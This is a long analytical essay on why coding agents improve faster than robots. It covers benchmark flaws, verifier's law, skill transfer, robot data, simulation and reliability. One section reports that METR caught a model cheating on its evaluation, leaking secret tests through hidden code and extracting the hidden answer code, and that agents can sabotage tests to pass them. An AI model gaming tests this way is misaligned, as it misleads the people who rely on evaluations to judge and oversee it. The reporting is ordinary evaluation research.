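*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two measurements of such errors. Wang and others found that on average 7.8% of the patches (proposed code changes) that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were wrong. This is a share of accepted answers, so it compares with the 17% of wrong answers in the first example, not with the 5%. Aleithan and others checked 251 patches from an older system by hand and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed.

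### What the audits found

Tests can also reject correct answers. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. The tests for one problem called a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One problem's tests covered three bugs in a mathematics library when its description covered only one.

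The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Yet the best score in Vals AI's September 2026 list was 97%. If Vals AI ran all 500 problems, that model must have passed most of the flawed ones. It may have guessed well or memorized the original fixes. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one such problem included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced the option the hidden tests required. Scores near 100% are therefore doubtful evidence of programming skill.

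OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After auditing that benchmark too, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Besides the earlier flaws, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests that covered too little, so incomplete solutions could pass.

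### When the model games the tests

Flawed tests are a bigger problem when a model looks for ways to exploit them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training on about 280 SWE-bench problems, recommends filtering the commands an agent may run, partly to stop the agent from passing the tests by sabotaging them.

METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task, as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

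The model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, while counting them as failures may hide the model's ability to solve some tasks honestly. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

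### What tests leave out

A program can pass a fair and complete set of tests and still be bad code. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists problems that such tests can overlook, including duplicated logic, needless complexity and fragile assumptions. These make code harder for people to understand and change. The harm may appear only months later, when somebody tries to add a feature, so it is hard to include in a training score that must be calculated straight away.

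In *The Coming Loop*, the programmer Armin Ronacher writes that, in his experience, models respond to each failure by adding another local safeguard instead of changing the design so that the failure cannot happen. If an agent repeats this without supervision, the program looks more robust but becomes harder to understand. Ronacher thinks agents working alone in 2026 produce worse code than he got the previous autumn, when people intervened more often. This is one programmer's opinion, and he says his standards are high, but it shows how code quality could fall while test scores rise.

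### Better tests, proofs and model reviewers

The most direct remedy is to write better tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that reject them. It also adds tests for parts of the changed code that the existing tests never ran.

Models can learn to write tests as well. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a generated test counted as valid if it failed on the broken program and passed on the repaired one. Reinforcement learning raised the share of valid tests by 22.6 percentage points to 62.2%. A valid test can still accept a wrong repair, because it has been checked against only one repair, the correct one. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore judges tests against several correct and incorrect repairs for each of 619 tasks.

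A formal proof can show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, not just the inputs a test tries. Brooker recommends formal tools such as Verus, which checks proofs about code, and TLA+, which checks the design of a system. A correct proof checker would bring f in the formula close to zero, but only for errors that the specification rules out. Somebody still has to write the specification, and if it is wrong, a program proven to follow it can still do the wrong thing. Brooker doesn't measure how much these tools help coding agents.

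A third option is to have another model review the code. *SWE-RM* (2025) used such a reviewer to score attempts during reinforcement learning. On several benchmarks, training with the reviewer alone worked about as well as training with tests alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with both scored 54.8%, about three points more than with tests alone. One likely reason is that a reviewer can score one failed attempt higher than another, while a pass-or-fail test gives both a zero.

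Models that review code can be unreliable. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) repeatedly rewrote the instructions of one such model. Of the reviewers it compared, only the best could tell failing DeepSWE patches from passing ones. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, investigator agents named weak tests as the main flaw in 4.1% of tasks, while human engineers did so in 9.4%. Model reviewers therefore seem more useful alongside tests and human reviewers than in place of them, particularly since weak tests let wrong answers through.

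### Why some software is harder to automate

If feedback makes coding agents effective, they should do best on software with precise automatic checks. Brooker predicts that in the long run system software, such as the part of a database that stores the data, will be easier for them than websites. A storage program has a fairly simple specification that tools can check without a person, whereas a website has to be easy to use, which people judge slowly and inconsistently. He also says agents are poor at overall design, which experts tend to judge by eye, and at programs that do several things at once, where a mistake may silently corrupt data.

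Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, reports almost the opposite order in *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others*. In his experience, agents speed up work on the visible part of websites most, followed by the servers behind them, then the infrastructure that keeps large services running, and finally research. He says agents are good at the popular languages for web pages and can open a browser to check their work.

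The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Ng describes present tools while Brooker predicts their long-term limits. Ng also says that models are still weak at visual design, and that coding agents build web pages quickly when somebody supplies the design or its polish doesn't matter. An agent can check whether a button works, but it is much worse at judging whether the page is pleasant to use. Ng's order also reflects how much public code models can learn from, which can give web pages an early advantage even if agents get worse feedback on them.

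Ronacher's experience fits the feedback explanation better. He finds that agents can work in long unsupervised loops when they translate a program into another language, make it faster or search it for security holes. An agent can check a translation against the original program, and it can time a program to see whether a change made it faster. He has had little success with loops for new code that he will have to maintain for years.

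All three accounts rest on personal experience, and Ng's view of research may be out of date. In an undated letter, he writes that agents help only marginally with research because so much of it consists of forming ideas and interpreting experiments. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were already completing many of the company's shorter research tasks. However, these included monitoring training runs and writing code, and it is easier to check that work than to judge whether an idea is worth testing.

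## Comparing feedback in coding and in physical work

Coding agents do best on software that a program can check quickly and precisely. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei extended this idea to all tasks with his "verifier's law", which states that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicted that AI will do every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

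Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in but very little time to check. For other tasks the opposite is true. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people in general.

He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on, which in slightly different words are:

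1. **Agreed truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. **Fast checks:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Many checks at once:** a computer, for example, can check thousands of solutions in parallel.
4. **Low noise:** the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. **Graded reward:** it is easy to rank solutions, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

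Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei says, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with.

The fifth property has more direct evidence. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared an all-or-nothing reward with one that gave credit for each part of a proof that the proof checker accepted. When the model had to write new code, it succeeded 93.5% of the time with the graded reward and 71.0% with the all-or-nothing reward. When it only had to repair the annotations that a proof needs, the difference was just 1.5 points.

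### How to score a kind of work

A physical task is easier to train on if it has three properties beyond those on Wei's list: each attempt takes little robot time, the scene is quick to reset, and failure does little harm. For a robot learning to stack wine glasses, the task does well on most of Wei's list, since anyone can see within seconds whether the stack is standing. But each attempt occupies a robot, somebody has to put the glasses back afterwards, and a failed attempt leaves broken glass. Harm matters because a model that learns by trial and error has to fail often.

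To score a kind of work, first pick one task from it and decide what counts as a trial and what serves as the verifier. Then give each property a 2 if the task already has it, a 1 if more effort or equipment could provide it, and a 0 if nobody knows how to provide it. These are rough scores for fixing a bug in a project with a good test suite, and for finding the highest-yielding wheat variety in field plots:

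| Property | Fixing a bug | Finding the best wheat variety |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | 2 (the bug report describes the right behaviour) | 2 (the grain can be weighed) |
| Fast checks | 2 (about a minute) | 0 (one season) |
| Many checks at once | 2 (thousands of copies) | 1 (needs more land) |
| Low noise | 1 (needs better tests) | 1 (needs more plots) |
| Graded reward | 1 (needs several tests per bug) | 2 (yield in kilograms) |
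| Low cost per trial | 2 (some computing) | 1 (needs machines for small plots) |
| Easy reset | 2 (delete the copy) | 0 (nobody can repeat last year's weather) |
| Little harm from failure | 2 (only the copy breaks) | 2 (one plot yields badly) |

The lowest scores are a better comparison than the totals. Wheat breeding scores higher than fixing the bug on graded reward, but this doesn't shorten the growing season. Different kinds of physical work also score low on different measures. Surgery gets faster feedback than wheat breeding because a surgeon can often see a mistake at once, but it scores 0 on harm.

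Wei points out that researchers can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, for instance writing test cases for a programming problem. Similarly, a new sensor could make a physical task easier to verify, and a good simulator could replace some physical trials.

### Parallel trials and successive rounds

The scores are only judgements, so the next step is to calculate two numbers:

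trials a year = parallel copies × cycles a year

successive rounds a year = cycles a year = one year / cycle time

If a software test lasts one minute and a developer can run 1,000 copies at once, the developer gets about 526 million trials a year in 525,600 successive rounds, one for each minute. If a breeder has 1,000 plots and one growing season a year, the breeder gets 1,000 trials in one round.

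The software figures leave out the time an agent needs to write each attempt. If that takes half an hour (another assumption), the developer gets about 17 million trials in 17,000 rounds, still far more than the breeder gets. Money can also limit the number of trials. At an assumed $50 a plot, a breeder with $10,000 could afford only 200.

More land would give the breeder more trials, but still only one round of them a year. Taylor, Payton and Raun compiled data from 362 past wheat experiments and found that plots in variety trials averaged 3.6 square metres. At that size, 526 million plots would cover about 1,900 square kilometres, an area larger than Greater London.

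The number of rounds matters whenever an attempt has to build on the results of earlier ones, as in reinforcement learning. Mehta and colleagues trained their coding model in 108 rounds of 128 attempts, adjusting the model in each round. At one round per yearly growing season, the same procedure would take 108 years. A breeder with enough land could run all 13,824 trials in one season, but no trial could then build on the results of another.

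A simple calculation shows why extra plots are a poor substitute for extra rounds of breeding. Suppose the true yields of possible varieties follow a bell curve and a trial always identifies the best variety tested. On average, the best of 1,000 varieties will be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85, so ten times as many plots add only about 0.6 standard deviations. A second round could add another 3.24 if the breeder could produce 1,000 new varieties that varied as much around the winner as the first set did around the mean. Descendants of one winner usually vary less, but even a fifth of that gain would match the gain from ten times as many plots.

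### What noise costs

A trial is less useful if its result depends partly on luck. Two plots of the same wheat will yield different amounts because of differences in soil, water and pests. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule of thumb for how many trials it takes to compare two groups:

trials per group ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

Here s is the standard deviation between trials of the same thing, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This number of trials gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, rounded up. On a bell curve, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

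If yield varies by an assumed 10% between plots, detecting a 5% gain takes 16 × (10/5)² = 64 plots per variety, so the breeder's 1,000 plots are enough for only about 15 varieties. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many plots, or 256 per variety.

Real fields are noisier than that. Taylor and colleagues found that the standard deviation averaged 13.7% of the yield in variety trials, and 13.3% in trials of fertiliser, weed control and tillage. At 13.7%, detecting a 5% gain takes about 120 plots per variety, but the variety trials averaged only 3.3. With so few plots, they could reliably detect only differences of about 30% or more, according to Lehr's rule, which is less accurate for such small numbers.

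Breeders can repeat a trial at more sites to average out differences between fields. They can't average out the weather so easily, because a dry year may favour one variety at every site. To find out which variety does best in a typical year, they have to repeat the trial in more years, so this kind of noise adds rounds as well as trials.

Test results in software are noisy too, since a coding agent may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. For success rates, Lehr replaces s² with q(1 − q), where q is the average success rate of the two groups. Detecting an improvement from 31% to 36% would take about 1,430 attempts with each version of the agent. But once the agents had written their solutions, all 2,860 one-minute tests could be finished in three minutes by running 1,000 at a time.

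### Quick feedback on small steps

Comparing a one-minute test with a one-season trial may be unfair, because physical work also gives quick feedback on small steps. A biologist who spills a sample while pipetting (moving small amounts of liquid between tubes) sees it immediately, just as a programmer immediately sees a typo. Some feedback in software is also slow. A company may have to wait months to learn whether people will buy its new program.

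This is a good reason to compare feedback at the same level:

| Question | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Did this step go right? | Seconds (the program starts) | Seconds (nothing spilled) |
| Does the result do what it should? | Minutes (it passes its tests) | Often weeks (the cells respond as expected) |
| Is it useful to people? | Months or years | Years |

The main difference, shown in the middle row, is that programmers can often specify in advance what software should do and test it the same day, because they designed the system themselves. Biologists study systems that nobody designed, so they may have to run a long experiment to find the right answer.

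The objection therefore changes which parts of physical work should be slow to automate. Pipetting could be much easier to train on than drug discovery, even though both are biology, because its cycle time is seconds. It would still score lower than a program on cost and resetting, since a pipetting robot needs a camera to detect a spill and somebody to wipe it up. Because tasks within a field can differ this much, the scoring procedure works best on single tasks, and a score for "biology" as a whole would mean little.

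### Whether skills carry over

Verifier's law would matter less if a model could learn skills on checkable tasks and use them on tasks that are hard to check. In his early 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that models already showed "substantial generalization" of this kind. He expected AI to do all coding within one or two years. He was 90% confident that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI that could do the work of a great many brilliant people, would exist within ten years. His remaining doubt was mostly about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR or writing a novel.

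Patel replied that this emphasis on verification hinted at doubt that models generalise. He said people become good both at things they can check and at things they can't. Amodei answered that generalisation isn't all or nothing. In his pessimistic case, models would learn all the checkable tasks but carry over only part of that ability to the rest.

Amodei based his optimism partly on the history of language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of fiction, and it did not generalise well to other text. GPT-2, trained on a broad collection of web pages, generalised better. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

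Published experiments, mostly on models much smaller than Anthropic's, give mixed results. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 models that developers had trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved in other areas. They then trained one model using only mathematics problems. With reinforcement learning, its average score on four tests that need little reasoning rose from 45.7% to 53.2%, though more than half of that gain came from a single test of answering questions in conversation. When they instead trained it to imitate a stronger model's solutions, the average fell to 29.0% or lower.

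*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less carry-over, even with reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but got 0.3 points worse on questions about law, finance and medicine. The researchers also trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on other knowledge. None of the copies improved significantly on the other two fields combined.

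The training subject also seems to matter. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on mathematics improved scores in all three other fields it tested, by up to 25.9 points, but training on database queries lowered the mathematics score by 4 points.

Most of these tests have answer keys, so they measure whether skills carry over from one checkable task to another. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to the real question. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy got mathematics problems and a program that checked its answers. Another got ordinary chat requests and a reward model, which is a model that has learned from people's preferences to score replies. Another language model then judged their replies to open-ended requests in two tests:

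| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with a checker | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat with a reward model | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics alone produced 45% of the improvement that chat training did on the first test, and 71% on the second. This fits Amodei's description of substantial but incomplete carry-over. Training on more checkable questions might not close the gap, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3% and 65.0%. Part of the gap could arise because the judge and the reward model favor similar answers, but the gap remained on Arena-Hard when Yin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting.

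Training on chat helped with mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The copy trained on chat never saw a correct answer, but it scored 79.2% on a mathematics test, while the copy trained on mathematics scored 79.8%. A checker may therefore be less necessary for learning than verifier's law suggests, at least when a reward model can replace it. Someone still has to collect the human preferences used to train the reward model.

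Training on one kind of task may improve performance on another partly by teaching good working habits. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and planning schedules. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, although the training included no software tasks. The model also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%. This is another study by the data seller Surge AI, and it reports only one training run. The researchers first had the model imitate a stronger one, which may explain some of the gain. A program could check the office tasks, so this too was carry-over between checkable tasks.

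Developers can also train models directly on tasks that have no automatic checker. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model by comparing pairs of its answers, on the principle that judging a story is easier than writing one. People preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Its score on a test of health answers also improved by 14.6%. The method would help less with growing crops than with writing novels, because judging a wheat variety's yield means waiting until harvest, while a reader can judge a story in minutes.

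None of these experiments included physical work. If skills from software do carry over to physical work, a model should need fewer trials to learn a new task, but each trial will take as long as before. Even if the model needed only ten rounds instead of the 108 in the earlier training example, ten rounds of crop trials would take ten years.

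## Training robots: data, simulation and reliability

Robots lag behind coding agents partly because their developers have far fewer recorded examples to start from than public code provides, and because simulators are least accurate where objects touch. Robots' jobs also leave less room for mistakes than coding does. Slow feedback can't be the main reason for the lag, since a robot that folds a shirt gets its result within a minute or two, far sooner than a wheat breeder does.

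### From camera images to motor commands

The startup Physical Intelligence has described one general robot model in detail. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain how it turns camera images and an instruction into movements:

1. A planning model breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps and picks the next one, for example "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator can add a picture of what the cameras should show a few seconds later if the step goes well.
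3. The main model takes in the step, the picture, up to four camera views with a few earlier frames, and the positions of the robot's joints.
4. It outputs the next 50 movements. Most of the company's robots make 50 movements a second, so this is one second of motion.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, and then the model produces a new set from fresh images.

In use, the robot therefore has a feedback loop much like a coding agent's. If the shirt slips out of its grip, the next images show this, and the model can change the robot's movements within about half a second.

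Google's Gemini Robotics 2 divides the work similarly. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, one model plans multi-step tasks and another turns what the robot sees and hears into motor commands. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the system can adapt to a new robot with a few hours of data and can control a humanoid's whole body, while earlier versions controlled only the upper body.

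Training works differently from the reinforcement learning that improves coding agents, because π0.7 learns mainly by imitation. Each example pairs what the cameras and joint sensors recorded at one moment with the movements that came next. Training adjusts the model to make the average of this quantity as high as possible:

log P(next movements | recent observations, context)

The context is the instruction and any other information about the task. The model scores well when it gives a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next, so nobody has to build a verifier. But it also learns to copy the demonstrator's mistakes.

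Ai and colleagues deal with this by labelling recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, they ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, they ranked recordings of laundry folding and trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Models trained with the labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, but without the labels, more data could make a model worse.

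### Where the examples come from

Programmers had published millions of lines of code for their own purposes before anyone trained a model on them. Robot developers mostly have to create their own training examples, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

The most direct way to collect training data is for a person to operate a robot remotely, often with a virtual reality headset. This records exactly the motor commands that the model must learn, but every hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the operator's time. Operators are also slow and clumsy, partly because they usually can't feel what the robot is touching.

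Video of people at work is cheaper. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* reports that in May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free and planned to sell recordings from cameras in the cleaners' caps. But a video contains no motor commands, and the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* that it is generally very hard to work out three-dimensional motion from flat images. The startup Generalist avoids part of this problem by having people wear or hold devices that record their movements as they work.

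Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on recordings of earlier models at work, including failures, and found that leaving these recordings out made it worse. Customers can supply such data too. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published results from Weave, a company that uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold laundry. When training included Weave's data, the robot had 42% fewer repeated missed grasps per load, and people had to intervene half as often. But Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild AI, told Understanding AI that a robot has to be somewhat useful before anyone will deploy it to collect data.

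The largest open dataset of robots doing tasks, ABC-130K, has only 3,500 hours of demonstrations. Private collections are much larger. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours, growing by more than 10,000 a week. By April 2026 the company had over half a million hours.

Goldberg calculated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train language models, and called this robotics' "100,000-year data gap". Generalist's half a million hours is 57 years, so by this measure it would need about 1,750 times as much data to match language models, though the size of the gap depends on the unit used.

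Counting raw data gives the opposite result. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models trained on. Generalist's half a million hours of camera recordings equal the waking hours of about 29 four-year-olds, assuming 12 hours awake a day. If a camera takes in as much data as an eye, those recordings would be over 1,000 times as much data as a language model's training text.

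Neither figure is a good guide to how well a robot will work, because an hour of video can show the same box being folded 300 times. π0.7 did much worse on new tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of their robot data than when they removed a random 20%. A better measure would be how many different situations the recordings cover, and whether they include movements and forces as well as the camera view.

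### Whether more data reliably helps

Generalist has measured how its models improve with data. It trained models on different amounts of general recordings and then on 16 sets of specific tasks. The error in predicting the next movement followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error, D is the amount of general data, and D_c and α are constants that Generalist fits for each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by 21%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. Developers can use a law like this to predict how much data an improvement will take, but collecting that much can be expensive.

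The prediction error is only a stand-in for success, so Generalist also ran the models on real robots in blind comparisons. Increasing the amount of general data raised the success rate in these tests too. The largest models, with 6 or 7 billion parameters, kept improving as the data grew, while those with 1 billion stopped improving early. The best results, with success rates of up to 99% on some tasks, needed over 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

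Five months later, Generalist reported similar success rates with about one hour of robot data per task. Some of the tasks were different and the company had changed its methods, so more data may not fully explain the result. The figures are also the company's own. Still, they support the view that general experience can replace much of the work of teaching each task, as it did for language models.

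### Why walking transfers and hammering doesn't

Simulation seems to offer a way around the data shortage, since a simulated robot never breaks and takes almost no effort to reset. But it is limited by the simulation gap, the difference between how things behave in a simulator and in the real world.

For walking, the gap between simulation and reality is small. The robot maker Figure used reinforcement learning to train a virtual copy of its humanoid over millions of walking attempts, gathering years of experience in a few hours. The model then worked on the physical robot. Skild AI trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn its legs in half. Developers also vary the simulated terrain thousands of times so that the model can handle a real floor as another variation.

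Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, explains in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* (2026) that walking is easier than handling objects because "the floor doesn't do anything." A hammer moves in the hand, and its motion depends on friction and where each finger presses.

A simple model of contact shows why small errors matter. If a robot arm behaves like a spring, then

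force = stiffness × distance

Suppose a robot arm aims for a point 2 millimetres behind a surface because the model's estimate of the surface's position is wrong. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the arm presses with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag, compared with 1 newton at 500 newtons per metre. An error too small to matter when waving an arm can therefore break an egg or push a nail sideways.

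Engineers have used force control for over 40 years. For example, they program a robot arm that writes on a whiteboard to be soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Agrawal, a roboticist quoted in the article, says force control has not been widespread in robots that use modern machine learning, although they need it to work at human speed.

Hammering also shows a second problem, which would exist even in a perfect simulator. In 2017 researchers tried to teach a simulated hand to hammer a nail by rewarding it only for success. A hand that moves at random almost never drives in a nail, so it learned nothing, like a coding model that fails every attempt. When the researchers also rewarded steps such as picking up the hammer, the hand learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours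 and held the hammer better.

That experiment took place in simulation, so it is weaker evidence about the simulation gap than about the value of demonstrations. The Allen Institute for AI provides more direct evidence. It generated 5,704 hours of handling tasks in 94,200 simulated scenes, and the model trained on this data could do several tasks on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers used only rigid and hinged objects. They left cloth, rope, food and close-fitting parts as an open problem because simulators are less accurate for these.

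Simulation may still help with some tasks by providing demonstrations. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a real robot doing a task after its model was shown a single simulated demonstration. The model had never trained on simulated data. The simulation only had to show what to do, because the model had already learned how to handle real objects.

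### Whether office work has a simulation gap

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) argues that office work has a similar gap. Programming languages have exact rules, so a model can practise in conditions very close to real programming. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check them. But almost every office job involves other people, and nobody can simulate them well. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

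If he is right, AI should learn the parts of office work that happen entirely on a computer much faster than the parts that depend on how people react. Some evidence fits this. Ritchie and colleagues had no trouble training a model on spreadsheets and schedules, which a program could check. But when models designed AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

Other evidence fits less well. OpenAI's agents handle much shorter tasks in the company's real research than the best models handle in METR's tests, even though much of that research is programming, where Lee thinks the gap is very small. Something else must explain at least part of the drop, and the agents' lack of knowledge about the project is a plausible cause. The slow spread of AI in law or sales is also inconclusive, because legal approval and old software would slow it even if models had practised perfectly.

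Developers can also train on people's judgements without simulating people, as Yin and colleagues did with their reward model. This works when somebody can judge the result straight away, as with a letter to a client. It helps much less with learning to keep that client for five years. Lee's argument therefore seems strong for sales and management, but weaker for accounting or drafting contracts.

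### What robots can do in tests

Videos are poor evidence of what robots can do. A clip may show the only success in 100 attempts, as the newsletter Second Thoughts points out, or a scene that avoids anything difficult. Sometimes human operators are controlling the robots, as they apparently were when Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024.

Even a genuine feat can be misleading. In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, but then crashed into the barrier because it could not stop (Candelon and Asséo, 2026, *The jagged frontier gets a body*).

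Tests that count failures are more informative. These are some of the best results from late 2025 and 2026:

| Model | What it had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's model of December 2025 | Household tasks such as peeling an orange, after training on each | 52% |
| π0.7 (April 2026) | Tasks seen in training | Often over 90% |
| π0.7 | New tasks, or known tasks on a robot that had never done them | 60–80% |
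| GEN-1 (April 2026) | Selected repetitive tasks, after about an hour of robot data each | 99% |
| GEN-1.5 (August 2026) | Ten short, simple tasks, after one demonstration | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | The same kind of tasks, after five minutes of data each | 83% |

The companies ran all of these tests themselves and chose most of the tasks. The household tasks came from a challenge that the roboticist Benjie Holson had published three and a half months earlier, and Physical Intelligence demonstrated 10 of his 15. The robot needed 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to learn to turn a sock inside out. On almost all the tasks, it took four to ten times as long as a person. In Leet and colleagues' test of models from several companies, the best general-purpose language model earned less than half the available credit.

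π0.7 did best on unfamiliar work in a test of shirt folding. Ai and colleagues had collected folding data only on small, light robots, then tried the model on a much heavier pair of arms. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. The model therefore matched people who were working through an unfamiliar machine, which is a much lower standard than a person folding a shirt by hand. Ai and colleagues also admit that, with so much training data, they can't always tell whether a task is really new to the model.

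Generalist's *GEN-1* reports three unbroken runs without help, in which robots folded 86 T-shirts, folded 200 boxes and packed 1,800 blocks. A robot with a 99% success rate would fold 86 shirts without a failure 42% of the time and 200 boxes 13% of the time. It would pack 1,800 blocks without a failure only about once in 70 million tries, so Generalist's robot must be far more reliable than 99% at that task. The shirt and box runs are weaker evidence of high reliability, because a company can publish its best run.

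GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with roughly 34 for earlier robotics models. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse that Understanding AI visited in May 2026, a Galbot robot took about 40 seconds to move each item from a shelf to a chute. Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast, but it had to train the robot for five minutes on every new product.

### When 99% is too low

If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, then

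chance of finishing the job = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish 99% of such jobs, it would need to succeed at 99.99% of steps. That means eliminating 99 of every 100 failures, which is why a useful product can come years after an impressive demonstration.

The formula is too pessimistic for a robot that can correct its mistakes. Let r be the share of failures it notices and repairs. Each step then succeeds with probability

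1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r)

If the robot repairs 90% of its failures, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it finishes 90% of the jobs. Generalist describes this kind of recovery in GEN-1, which could put down a badly held washer and pick it up again. Better recovery may therefore matter more than better first attempts, although a robot can't repair some failures, such as a spilled glass of wine.

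Even for single steps, 99% reliability may be too low. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that a robot making 10,000 movements a day at 99% reliability would make 100 mistakes a day. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds and fails on 1% of them has a failure about every 20 minutes. A factory might accept this if one worker can clear jams for several robots, but a hospital could hardly accept the same failure rate in a robot that lifts patients.

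Robots can also break down. Researchers who controlled a humanoid remotely in 2025 found that its motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes. Users of the Unitree G1, a common humanoid, now get 5 to 15 minutes of work from it before a 10-minute pause. At Agility Robotics, a few robots began to fall when they crouched, because a circuit board had slowly bent until a cable came loose. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so a short test would not have found it.

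### Driverless taxis

Driving a taxi is a physical job that companies have automated in some places. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. In 2015 the project's leader, Chris Urmson, said he was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. The next year, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years.

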